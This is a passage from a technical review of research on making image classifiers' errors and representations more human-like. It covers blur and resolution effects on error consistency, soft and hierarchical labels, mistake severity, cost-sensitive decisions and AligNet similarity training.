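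Jaini and colleagues suggested that the noise in diffusion training, or the generative objective itself, might be responsible. Noise hides fine texture more than overall shape, so a network trained on noisy images should come to rely on shape. When they added diffusion-style noise to an ordinary ResNet-50's images during both training and testing, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its κ with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 56% to 43%. With noise only during training, shape bias rose to 57% and κ to 0.24. The experiment explains some of the shape bias but not why Imagen's errors were so human-like.

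The rival explanation is Imagen's low input resolution, and Jaini and colleagues listed differences in resolution among their study's limitations. Imagen normally generates a 64 by 64 pixel image with one network and enlarges it with two more, but the classifier used only the first network. Most of the other models took images of 224 by 224 pixels or more. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, much as blurring does.

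Wolff and colleagues tested whether this loss of detail could account for Imagen's result. They took OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP trained on two billion images with captions, and changed only the test images. In one condition they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. The table combines their results with those of Jaini and colleagues:

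| Observer | Input size in pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 64 × 64 | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 × 256 | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| OpenCLIP | 224 × 224 | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk | 224 × 224, after shrinking to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 224 × 224 | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

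Blurring the images raised OpenCLIP's κ from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining, which halved the remaining gap between Imagen and people. Blur also raised κ for most of the other models in the study, including ordinary ResNets, but κ fell again when the blur became too strong. A network can therefore exceed Imagen's agreement with people without a generative objective.

The results for the other generative models also suggest that Imagen's high κ is due to its low resolution. Stable Diffusion and Parti, which builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, used a higher resolution, and neither had a higher κ than unblurred OpenCLIP. Low resolution can't explain their high shape bias, though, so generative training or something that accompanies it may still encourage the use of shape. Wolff and colleagues showed that removing fine detail is enough to produce a gain of this size in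 other models. This makes it the most likely explanation of Imagen's κ, but they did not confirm it by running Imagen at a higher resolution.

The blur lowered OpenCLIP's average accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Accuracy and κ partly conflict on this benchmark, so some loss was probably unavoidable. But the closer match in accuracy is unlikely to explain much of the gain in κ. Even with the original accuracy gap, κ could have reached about 0.84, although the gap may have been larger in some conditions.

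### Why blur makes a network's errors more human

Wolff and colleagues explain the effect by what people can see in the 200 milliseconds each image was shown. Contrast sensitivity describes how faint a pattern of light and dark stripes a person can see. With plenty of time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width and less sensitive to wider or narrower ones. In a brief flash, sensitivity peaks at wider stripes, so people mainly lose the fine detail.

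A Gaussian blur has a similar effect. It reduces the contrast of a striped pattern by the factor

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the blur in pixels and f is the number of light-dark pairs per pixel. With σ = 2.5, the blur halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every 13 pixels or so. At the size at which people saw the images, that is about six pairs per degree of visual angle. Wider stripes are almost unaffected, and much narrower ones disappear.

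Wolff and colleagues used published measurements of contrast sensitivity to calculate which Gaussian blur comes closest to human vision at 200 milliseconds. It was about 2.5 pixels, which was also the value that had given the highest κ. When they filtered the images with the human sensitivity curve itself, κ was 0.365. This is stronger evidence than the best blur alone, because they took the curve from earlier vision research and did not tune it to the benchmark. They also trained a filter directly on the benchmark's images and human answers. This filter removed mostly fine detail and reached a κ of 0.38, but that figure is probably somewhat too high because they tested the filter on the same images.

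On this account, people and networks differed in earlier experiments partly because people had only a brief glimpse of each image, while networks received every pixel. A network may recognise an object from fine detail that a person had no time to see, or be misled by faint noise that a person would hardly notice. Blurring the images removes both the detail and the noise. Training on blurred images is different because the network learns to cope with blur. Wolff and colleagues cite an earlier attempt at this in which κ stayed below 0.2.

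The explanation applies only to brief viewing. With more time, people would see finer detail, and a different filter would presumably match them better. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing because κ would be hard to interpret. People would make few errors, many of them random slips, and would have time to move their eyes and reason about the picture. It is unknown whether a blurred network would resemble people who look for longer.

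### Changing the objective and nothing else

Blur shows that a generative objective is not necessary for Imagen's level of agreement, but it does not show whether the objective has any effect of its own. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested this with networks that differed only in how much of their training was generative. They used the fact that softmax probabilities stay the same when every class score rises by the same amount. Ordinary training therefore leaves the overall level of the scores free, and a network can use this level to represent how typical an image is:

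p(x) ∝ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here x is the image and sⱼ is the score of class j. The differences between the scores indicate the class, and their overall level indicates whether the image looks like the training images.

Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data but different weightings of two training objectives. Training maximised a weighted sum of ln p(class | image), the negative of ordinary cross-entropy, and ln p(image), the generative part. The weight α ranged from 0 (purely ordinary training) to 1 (purely generative training).

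On altered images, κ with people was highest for a roughly even mixture of the two objectives. The low agreement at α = 1 means little, because a network trained without labels cannot learn which score belongs to which class. The comparison with α = 0 is more informative, since that network had ordinary training and agreed with people less than the mixtures did. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the network trained at α = 0.8 most closely matched the range of answers people gave, even though its training data did not include those answers.

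A generative component can therefore make errors somewhat more human-like when everything else stays the same, but even the best mixture had a lower κ than Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute that difference to the larger models' broader training data and use of language. Imagen's low resolution probably also contributes to its higher κ.

### Training on eight broad classes

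Changing the labels also changes the objective, even if the loss function and images stay the same. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, kept cross-entropy and the ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 classes with as few as two. They computed an embedding of every photograph with an existing network such as CLIP, found the direction in which the embeddings varied most, and split the photographs in half along it. Splitting along the next direction gave four classes, and a third split gave eight. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels.

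Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with people using data from an experiment in which about 12,000 participants saw three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. From 4.7 million of these choices, earlier researchers had estimated how similar people find each pair of 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner calculated similarities for the same pairs from each network's internal activity and correlated the two sets of values.

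Networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched human judgments better than networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and better than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP itself. The eight-class network was closer to human judgments for 82% of the kinds of object, and the advantage held for each of ten groups such as animals, food and vehicles. A network trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs also matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

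The broad labels were based on CLIP's grouping of the photographs, so they may have passed on some of what CLIP had learned. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these labels also gave better results on similarity judgments than training on the 1,000 classes, though the improvement was smaller than with the CLIP-derived labels.

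Training on broad classes apparently leads to brain-like activity only if the classes follow distinctions that matter for recognising objects. Mehta and Bonner also split the photographs by their raw pixel values, so that the classes reflected properties such as brightness. The activity of networks trained on these classes resembled activity in the higher visual areas of human and macaque brains only weakly, and less than an untrained network's did.

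All these results concern networks' internal representations, not their errors. The similarity values are averages over about 14 photographs of each kind of object, so they can't show which individual photographs a network tends to get wrong. An eight-class network also has no separate outputs for "dog" and "cat". Comparing its errors with people's would require a new final layer trained on finer labels, and that training might make it behave somewhat more like a 1,000-class network. A network whose representations of animals and vehicles are well separated might label fewer dogs "truck", which would make its errors easier to explain even if it failed on the same photographs as before.

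## Putting knowledge about classes into the training labels

Mehta and Bonner changed a network's targets by merging 1,000 classes into a few broad ones. Soft labels keep all the classes but spread each target over several of them, so mistaking a dog for a truck can increase the loss more than mistaking it for a cat.

### What a soft label rewards

Suppose the target for a photograph of a dog is 0.7 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for truck. All three classes now contribute to the cross-entropy, and a prediction of 0.4 for dog, 0.5 for cat and 0.1 for truck has a loss of

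L = −(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.05 ln 0.1) = 0.93

The table gives the loss of four predictions under both kinds of label:

| Prediction (dog, cat, truck) | Loss with one-hot label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards cat (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Leaning towards truck (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Equal to the soft label (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Confident and right (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1.40 |

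The corrections during training also change. The gradient for each class score is still the predicted probability minus the target. For the truck-leaning prediction, this gives −0.3 for dog, −0.15 for cat and +0.45 for truck, so the next step raises the cat score as well as the dog score and lowers only the truck score.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of this soft label. Its target probability for dog is 70%, so a confident right answer has a higher loss than the truck mistake. That is sensible for a blurred photograph in which three out of ten people see something other than a dog, but not for a sharp one. It therefore matters whether each image has its own soft label or all dogs share one.

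### Fifty answers for every photograph

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected CIFAR-10H, a dataset with a separate soft label for each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They recruited 2,571 people online, and each person sorted 200 of the small photographs into the ten classes by clicking on a label, with no time limit. This produced 511,400 answers, or about 50 per image. If 35 out of 50 people call an image a dog and 15 call it a cat, its soft label is 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

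Only the test images had these labels, so Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of convolutional network on 9,000 of the test images at a time and tested them on the 50,000 images normally used for training. Average accuracy was 84.5% with the human labels and 83.5% with one-hot labels. The gain was larger on less familiar images, such as ImageNet photographs of gazelles whose correct label was "deer", where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. With the human labels, the networks' second choices also improved by about five percentage points, and the networks were much less confident when wrong.

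In a second experiment, they started with networks already trained on the 50,000 images and continued training on the 9,000, a procedure called fine-tuning. They then measured the cross-entropy between each network's probabilities and people's answers on the remaining 1,000 images. The table shows three of the eight networks, and lower values mean a closer fit:

| Targets in fine-tuning | ResNet | DenseNet | Shake-Shake |
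|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| One-hot labels | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Human votes, averaged over each class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Human votes for each image | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Replacing one-hot labels with class averages gave 40% to 74% of the improvement that came from using separate votes for each image. Much of what people know about the images is therefore general knowledge of which classes look alike. But some of the improvement doesn't depend on human knowledge. Mixup blends two photographs and mixes their one-hot labels in the same proportion, and for three of the eight networks it came closer to people's answers than class averages did. Any method that makes a network less certain tends to improve its score on this measure. Separate votes for each image still gave a better fit than mixup for every network. Peterson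 and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with any of the human labels.

The networks fine-tuned on human votes also withstood adversarial changes somewhat better. After a simple one-step attack, accuracy was higher with human labels for five of the eight networks, by as much as 12 points, but lower for two. A stronger attack in many small steps reduced accuracy to 1% with human labels and 0% with one-hot labels, so human labels gave little practical protection. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the attacks raised the loss much less with human labels, though lower confidence alone would have that effect.

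The study compares probabilities with the spread of people's answers, but it does not report whether the networks misclassified the same photographs as people.

### Three sources of class similarity

Collecting fifty opinions per photograph is expensive, and Olmo and colleagues argue that it is often unnecessary, because people would find "airplane" an unreasonable answer for a dog of any breed. They therefore rated how acceptable a mistake is once for each pair of classes, in a table W with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Wᵢⱼ is higher the more acceptable it is to label an image of class i as class j. They filled the table from three sources.

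The first source was the votes in CIFAR-10H, averaged over all images of a class. For the second, 50 online workers looked at 36 sample images of a class and rated how reasonable each of the other nine classes would be as a wrong answer, from 0 (highly unreasonable) to 4 (highly reasonable). The third was WordNet, which requires no new human judgments. The path similarity of two nouns is 1 / (1 + the number of links between them in WordNet's hierarchy). "Dog" and "cat" are four links apart, through "canine", "carnivore" and "feline", so their similarity is 0.2.

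The sources differ on some pairs of classes. Cars and trucks are more similar according to the workers and WordNet than according to the votes. People looking at a photograph seldom call a truck a car, even though the mistake seems reasonable.

Olmo and colleagues call their training objective a weighted loss function:

L = −Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ln pⱼ

This is cross-entropy with row i of the table in place of the one-hot label. The row is a soft label if it adds up to 1, and otherwise a soft label multiplied by the row's sum, which only changes how much the class influences training. Olmo and colleagues prove that the loss rises when a high probability moves from a more acceptable class to a less acceptable one. The increase is the difference between the two weights multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the dog example it is (0.25 − 0.05) × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or 0.32, which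 is the gap between the losses of 0.93 and 1.25.

The new targets had a price in accuracy. The table shows results for a ResNet on the CIFAR-10 test set, on a harder set of new photographs called CIFAR-10+, and on ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object:

| Targets | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10+ | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 91.85% | 48.80% | 65.20% |
| Class ratings | 91.17% | 47.50% | 63.70% |
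| WordNet | 86.03% | 44.90% | 56.71% |
| Image votes | 83.61% | 43.23% | 55.50% |

WordNet connects every noun to every other, so labels based on it give all ten classes some probability, which may explain part of their drop in accuracy. The poor result for image votes is puzzling, since Peterson and colleagues lost no accuracy with votes averaged in the same way. The drops may come more from how the network was trained than from the labels. The WordNet labels did much better when Olmo and colleagues used them to fine-tune larger networks. Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes (from 70.48% to 70.63%), and fell by less than a point on ImageNet (from 79.68% to 78.74%).

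### Were the mistakes more reasonable?

Olmo and colleagues scored the mistakes on images that all four classifiers got wrong. For each image, the classifier whose answer was most similar to the true class earned a point, and tied classifiers shared it. On the CIFAR-10 test set, standard training came first with 80 points, ahead of class ratings (76), WordNet (73) and image votes (67). The comparison used only 298 images, so the ranking is weak evidence for any method, but it doesn't support the idea that soft labels improve the mistakes classifiers make on familiar images.

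On the more than 10,000 shared errors in CIFAR-10+, WordNet received 27% of the points, class ratings 26%, standard training 24% and image votes 23%. The differences are small, and the scoring favoured the new methods because it measured similarity by averaging the same three sources that supplied their targets. On CIFAR-100, the standard and WordNet-trained networks gave the same wrong answer on 69% of the images that both missed. The WordNet network's answer was closer to the true class on 18% and further away on 13%. The standard network's stranger answers included "bottle" for a kangaroo and "dolphin" for a girl.

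The effect was much larger in people's ratings. Olmo and colleagues showed online workers 50 mistakes on ImageNet photographs and 60 on CIFAR-10+, and asked them to rate how reasonable each was on the same scale from 0 to 4. The average rating for ImageNet rose from 1.46 with standard training to 2.90 with WordNet labels. For CIFAR-10+, it rose from 0.74 to between 1.73 and 1.80 with the three kinds of soft label.

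However, these mistakes were not typical, because they came only from images that every classifier got wrong with answers far from the true class. If that choice favoured images on which the standard network did especially badly, almost any other network would look better on them. The ratings also didn't match the automatic scores. On CIFAR-10+, image votes had the highest human rating (1.80) but the lowest automatic score, so the researchers' measure of closeness doesn't quite capture what people mean by a reasonable mistake. The workers also judged each answer after seeing it, which tests whether people can explain a mistake but not whether they could have predicted it.

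### Mistake severity

A hierarchy of classes can also supply the distances. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) define the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest common ancestor, the lowest point in the hierarchy where the true and predicted classes meet. If dogs and cats meet one level up, at "animal", and dogs and trucks meet only at the top, two levels up, then calling a dog a cat has severity 1 and calling it a truck has severity 2. Networks came to make far fewer mistakes on ImageNet, but the average severity of those that remained barely changed.

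Bertinetto and colleagues tried two objectives. The first, hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE), keeps the one-hot label and splits the probability of the correct class into steps down the tree:

p(dog) = p(animal) × p(dog | animal)

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these steps, each with its own weight. With all weights equal to 1, it is ordinary cross-entropy. With a weight of 0.5 on the lower step, confusing two animals costs less than confusing an animal with a vehicle:

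| Prediction | −ln p(animal) | −ln p(dog given animal) | Equal weights | Lower step halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards cat | 0.105 | 0.811 | 0.916 | 0.511 |
| Leaning towards truck | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.805 |

The second objective uses soft labels, in which the target for a class decreases with its distance d from the correct class and is proportional to exp(−βd). The distance is the severity divided by the height of the tree. In the small tree with β = 4, the label for a dog image is 0.87 for dog, 0.12 for cat and 0.02 for truck. A large β gives an almost one-hot label.

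They tested both on 608 ImageNet classes and on 1,010 species from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. These are the ImageNet results for a ResNet-18:

| Objective | Error rate | Average severity of mistakes | Average severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| HXE, mild weighting | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| HXE, strong weighting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
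| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

Making mistakes milder also made them more frequent. For the soft labels, one reason is that the incorrect classes can together outweigh the correct one. With β = 5, even the most distant class has a weight of exp(−5), or 0.0067, relative to the correct class. The other 607 classes together have a weight of at least 4, which leaves the correct class with no more than 20% of the target.

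### Milder mistakes or more mild mistakes

The last column of the table, which counts a correct answer as severity 0, points to a problem with measuring the average severity of mistakes. A classifier can lower this average just by making extra mild mistakes, as *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) shows. Suppose a classifier makes ten mistakes of severity 10 and ten of severity 2, an average of 6. If it makes ten more of severity 2, the average falls to 4.7, although it has corrected none of the original mistakes.

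When Karthik and colleagues counted mistakes at each level of the class hierarchy, networks trained with strong HXE weights or very soft labels made about as many severe mistakes as the standard network, and many more mild ones. Averaged over all images, no earlier hierarchy method clearly beat cross-entropy. The soft labels also made the networks' confidence match their accuracy less well. With β = 5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the ImageNet classes was 59 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for cross-entropy. A standard correction reduced the gap only to 11 points.

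Karthik and colleagues left training alone and changed the decision rule instead, choosing the answer with the lowest expected severity according to the network's probabilities. They prove that the rule always picks a class whose probability is above 0.5. Two candidate answers can differ in severity only when the true class lies within the smallest branch that contains both. If h is the height of that branch and p the probability of the favourite, the branch adds at most h(1 − p) to the favourite's expected severity and at least hp to its rival's, which is larger when p is above 0.5. Modern networks usually give one class a probability that high, so the rule rarely changes the top answer and mainly improved the order of the runners-up.

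Newer methods have also made most of their progress on the runners-up, which matter to someone who sees a list of candidates. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) gives every node of the tree its own dimension in the network's internal representation. A photograph of a dog should activate "dog", "mammal" and "animal", so classes that share more ancestors have more similar representations. On iNaturalist, this raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.2% and lowered the average severity of mistakes from 2.23 to 2.06. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed at 77.8% and severity fell from 2.33 to 2.21. On aircraft models, accuracy rose by about two points but severity stayed at 2.09.

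This approach avoids the earlier trade-off with accuracy, but errors in the top prediction are only slightly less severe. The improvement is larger over the 20 most probable classes, where the average distance from the correct class on iNaturalist fell from 3.37 to 1.72. The decision rule of Karthik and colleagues, applied to a network trained with HXE, had already reached 1.75.

### Hierarchies that raise accuracy

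Other recent work uses the hierarchy mainly to make a network more accurate. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* (Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) assigns each image to its class and to every broader group that contains it. Its loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true class probabilities minimise its expected value. Class-wide soft labels lack this property because they train the network to be unsure even about a perfectly clear image of a dog. The paper reports both higher accuracy and fewer predictions far from the true class in the hierarchy.

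*When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) also gives part of the target to the groups above the correct class. In the small tree, the target might be 0.6 for "dog", 0.24 for "animal" and 0.16 for the top of the tree. The network's probability for "animal" includes its probabilities for dog and cat, so an answer that leans towards cat earns partial credit. When the loss is written out, it weights the two steps of HXE by 0.84 and 0.6, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

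This loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 points. Some of that gain reflects unstable training. With standard training on bird photographs, for example, ResNet-50 was 12 points less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34, and several rival methods failed completely with one of the networks. In a cleaner test, where only a final layer was trained on top of a fixed network, the loss raised accuracy from 53.9% to 59.0% on aircraft, from 83.5% to 85.0% on birds and from 96.6% to 96.9% on CIFAR-100.

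Chan and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50's accuracy in identifying the aircraft family rose by an average of 7.2 points. Its accuracy in identifying the exact aircraft model rose too, from 69.9% to 80.6%, and whenever the model is correct, the family is also correct. The gain in family accuracy therefore doesn't show that the remaining mistakes were milder.

Class descriptions can reduce severe mistakes without retraining. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) changes the text that CLIP compares with each image and reports fewer severe mistakes than other ways of writing that text on four of five datasets.

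### Knowledge graphs

A tree records one kind of relation, but objects can be alike in several ways. A drum looks like a barrel, belongs with the violin among musical instruments, and is used for hitting, like a hammer. In *Context-driven Visual Object Recognition based on Knowledge Graphs*, Monka, Halilaj and Rettinger (2022) recorded such facts in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "a horse is a mammal". They made separate versions for appearance, taxonomy and function. A program turned each version into a list of numbers for each class, and a ResNet-18 learned to produce a list close to its class's list for each image.

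Taxonomy lowered accuracy when the graph alone determined the lists for the classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 85.9%, with losses of about 30 points each for cats and deer, and accuracy on a 100-class part of ImageNet fell from 58.6% to 39.0%. The functional version changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.4 points. When the graph and the images shaped the lists together, accuracy no longer fell, but the graph lost most of its influence.

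The versions led to different answers for some images, and Monka and colleagues consider some of these answers more reasonable, such as mistaking one bird for another. They gave examples but did not compare the mistakes with people's.

### Taxonomy, appearance and harm

Distance in a taxonomy often stands in for how easily people would confuse two objects by sight and how much damage the confusion does. A dolphin is biologically closer to a bat than to a shark, but most people would forgive a classifier far more readily for calling a dolphin a shark than for calling it a bat.

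Hierarchies carry some visual information. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in the iNaturalist tree, their networks learned the shuffled distances much less well than the original ones. Evidently, a training objective can't teach a network just any set of distances between classes, because similar-looking images tend to produce similar outputs. This also limits how far engineers can use labels to enforce distinctions that matter in practice but are hard to see.

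The harm a mistake causes can match taxonomic distance even less well. Bertinetto and colleagues open with the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. Yet WordNet classes people and trees as organisms and lampposts as artefacts, so the dangerous mistake would count as the milder one under their own measure. Olmo and colleagues make a similar point about the kangaroo. Labelling it "boy" may seem stranger than some other mistakes, but a car would stop for a boy and might not stop for a bottle.

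The starkest case is Google's image software mislabelling Black people as gorillas. Humans and gorillas belong to the same family, so the error counts as minor in a biological taxonomy. But racists have long used the same comparison to degrade Black people, which makes the error one of the worst such software can produce. Olmo and colleagues cite a report by the journalist James Vincent that Google responded by removing gorillas from its labels. Removing the label prevents the error but also leaves the software unable to recognise gorillas.

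Soft labels can't fully solve this problem, even if people fill in the table by hand. The lowest possible target is 0, and a one-hot label already assigns 0 to every wrong class. A soft label can reduce the penalty for some errors, but it can't penalize "gorilla" more heavily than a one-hot label does. That requires explicit penalties for particular errors, either in the loss or in the decision rule. Unlike distances in a class tree, these penalties can also depend on the direction of the error, since mistaking a tree for a person is much less serious than the reverse.

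In some fields, experts can say which errors matter. *HemaHier* (Bozorgpour, 2026) classifies bone-marrow cells, where confusing neighbouring stages of the same cell line is much less serious than confusing two cell lines. A classifier that used this structure made fewer mistakes than one that didn't, and a smaller share of its mistakes were severe. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) lets testers set the penalties in the tree of classes themselves. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses a full table of penalties, so calling an animal a vehicle can carry a different penalty from calling a vehicle an animal. Training with these penalties lowered the average penalty on CIFAR-10 compared with standard training. A method that also estimated the network's uncertainty lowered it by at least another 38%, with similar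 or better accuracy, though the network was a small, old design.

With costs like these, a decision rule can reject the network's top class even when that class has a high probability. If missing a person costs 100 and stopping for a tree costs 1, a classifier that gives 0.95 to "tree" and 0.05 to "person" should answer "person", because the expected cost is 0.95 instead of 5. The rule only helps if the network's probabilities are reliable. If the image shows a person but the network gives "person" a probability of 0.001, the expected cost of answering "tree" is just 0.1, so the rule still answers "tree".

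## Training classifiers to match human similarity judgments and attention

Soft labels change the answers a network learns to give. Researchers have also tried to change how networks reach their answers, by training them to judge the similarity of images as people do or to rely on the same parts of an image. Such training often brings a network closer to people on the measure it targets, but few studies have tested whether it also makes the network's errors more human-like.

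### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Someone who picks the truck from a dog, a cat and a truck has in effect judged the dog and the cat to be the most similar pair. Mehta and Bonner used THINGS, the largest collection of such choices, to test their networks trained on broad classes.

A network's answer comes from its embeddings of the three images. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

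similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The two images with the highest similarity form the pair, and the third is the odd one out. If the similarity is 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.3 for dog and truck, and 0.2 for cat and truck, the truck is the odd one out. Guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. No model could exceed about 67% on THINGS, because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

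Some disagreements between people and networks are systematic. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from images of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of the background colour and texture.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) examined what makes a network agree with people on this task. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated only weakly with agreement (0.10). Agreement varied substantially among versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives, but was about the same across architectures trained with cross-entropy. Larger networks did not consistently agree more with people. The models that agreed most were trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied sets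 of labelled images than ImageNet. For the image-text models, as with CLIP's errors, the effects of data and objective are hard to separate.

Networks trained to detect how far an image had been rotated were especially bad at matching human similarity judgments. Hermann and colleagues had found that this kind of training raised shape bias, so a stronger preference for shape does not guarantee a closer match.

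### AligNet

Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a simple linear transformation of a network's embeddings, fitted to human choices, improved agreement with humans on objects left out of the fitting. Much of the necessary information was therefore already in the embeddings. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built a training method called AligNet on this result.

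Training a whole large network on the THINGS choices soon makes it overfit and lose other skills, because the dataset has millions of choices about very few images. AligNet avoids this in three steps.

First, the researchers made a "teacher" from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They left SigLIP itself unchanged and trained only a small adapter on its embeddings:

x′ = Wx + b

The adapter learned from estimates of how likely people were to choose each pair in a triplet, so ambiguous triplets remained ambiguous. A penalty on changes to the embeddings helped preserve which images were close neighbours. The adapter raised SigLIP's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

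Second, the teacher produced far more judgments than people could. A program clustered the ImageNet training photographs by the teacher's embeddings, then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, softmax turned the teacher's three pairwise similarities into probabilities.

Third, the researchers trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities. If tₖ is the teacher's probability for pair k and sₖ the student's, the loss for a triplet is

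L = Σₖ tₖ ln(tₖ / sₖ)

The teacher's probabilities work like a soft label over three pairs of images instead of a list of classes. If the teacher assigns the pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.20. The loss is zero when the two sets match. A further penalty keeps the student's parameters close to their original values.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The three images came from three different categories, from one category, or two from one category and one from another. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of people before and after AligNet training, in per cent:

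| Observer | Three categories | One category | Two from one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| One person | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Before AligNet training, the label-trained ViT-B could usually tell which two images belonged to the same category, but was close to guessing when all three images came from different categories. One might expect this from one-hot labels, which separate the classes without indicating which ones are related. The result may exaggerate the problem, though, because it comes from the layer before the class scores. The 2022 study found that in networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the class scores agree better with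 people than that layer does. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels also did better than the ViT-B, at 46.5%.

After training, several models scored higher than a single person, as a model that learns the typical answer can.

Only part of the gain came from human judgments. In a control experiment, the students learned from SigLIP without the adapter, and so without human judgments. ViT-B's score on triplets from three categories still rose from 36.1% to 56.2%, nearly two thirds of its full gain. DINOv2's score fell from 57.4% to 49.4%, so its gain depended on the human judgments.

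After training, the students' uncertainty also better reflected which comparisons people found difficult. On triplets from three categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. The AligNet models agreed with human odd-one-out choices more often (57.9% compared with 48.0%) and better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that helps to recognise objects.

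AligNet training also made classification more robust. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. When a model learns to classify a photograph that people recognise, it stops making an error that they would not make. Accuracy also improved when the test images showed different subtypes from the training images, such as other breeds of dog. Researchers mostly compare human and machine errors on corrupted images and on renditions such as drawings and sculptures. The average gains on these were smaller (1.8 and 1.4 points, respectively), and the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both.

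Muttenthaler and colleagues did not measure error consistency, but their results give some reason to expect errors that are easier to explain. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, they were closer to other animals. Such a network might be more likely to mistake a lizard for another animal than for a fruit, but nobody asked people to judge its mistakes.

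### Similarity that depends on the other images

AligNet gives each image one fixed embedding, so the similarity it assigns to a given pair of images never changes, whereas people's judgments depend on what else they see. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) added this kind of context. Context here means another image, not the scene around an object.

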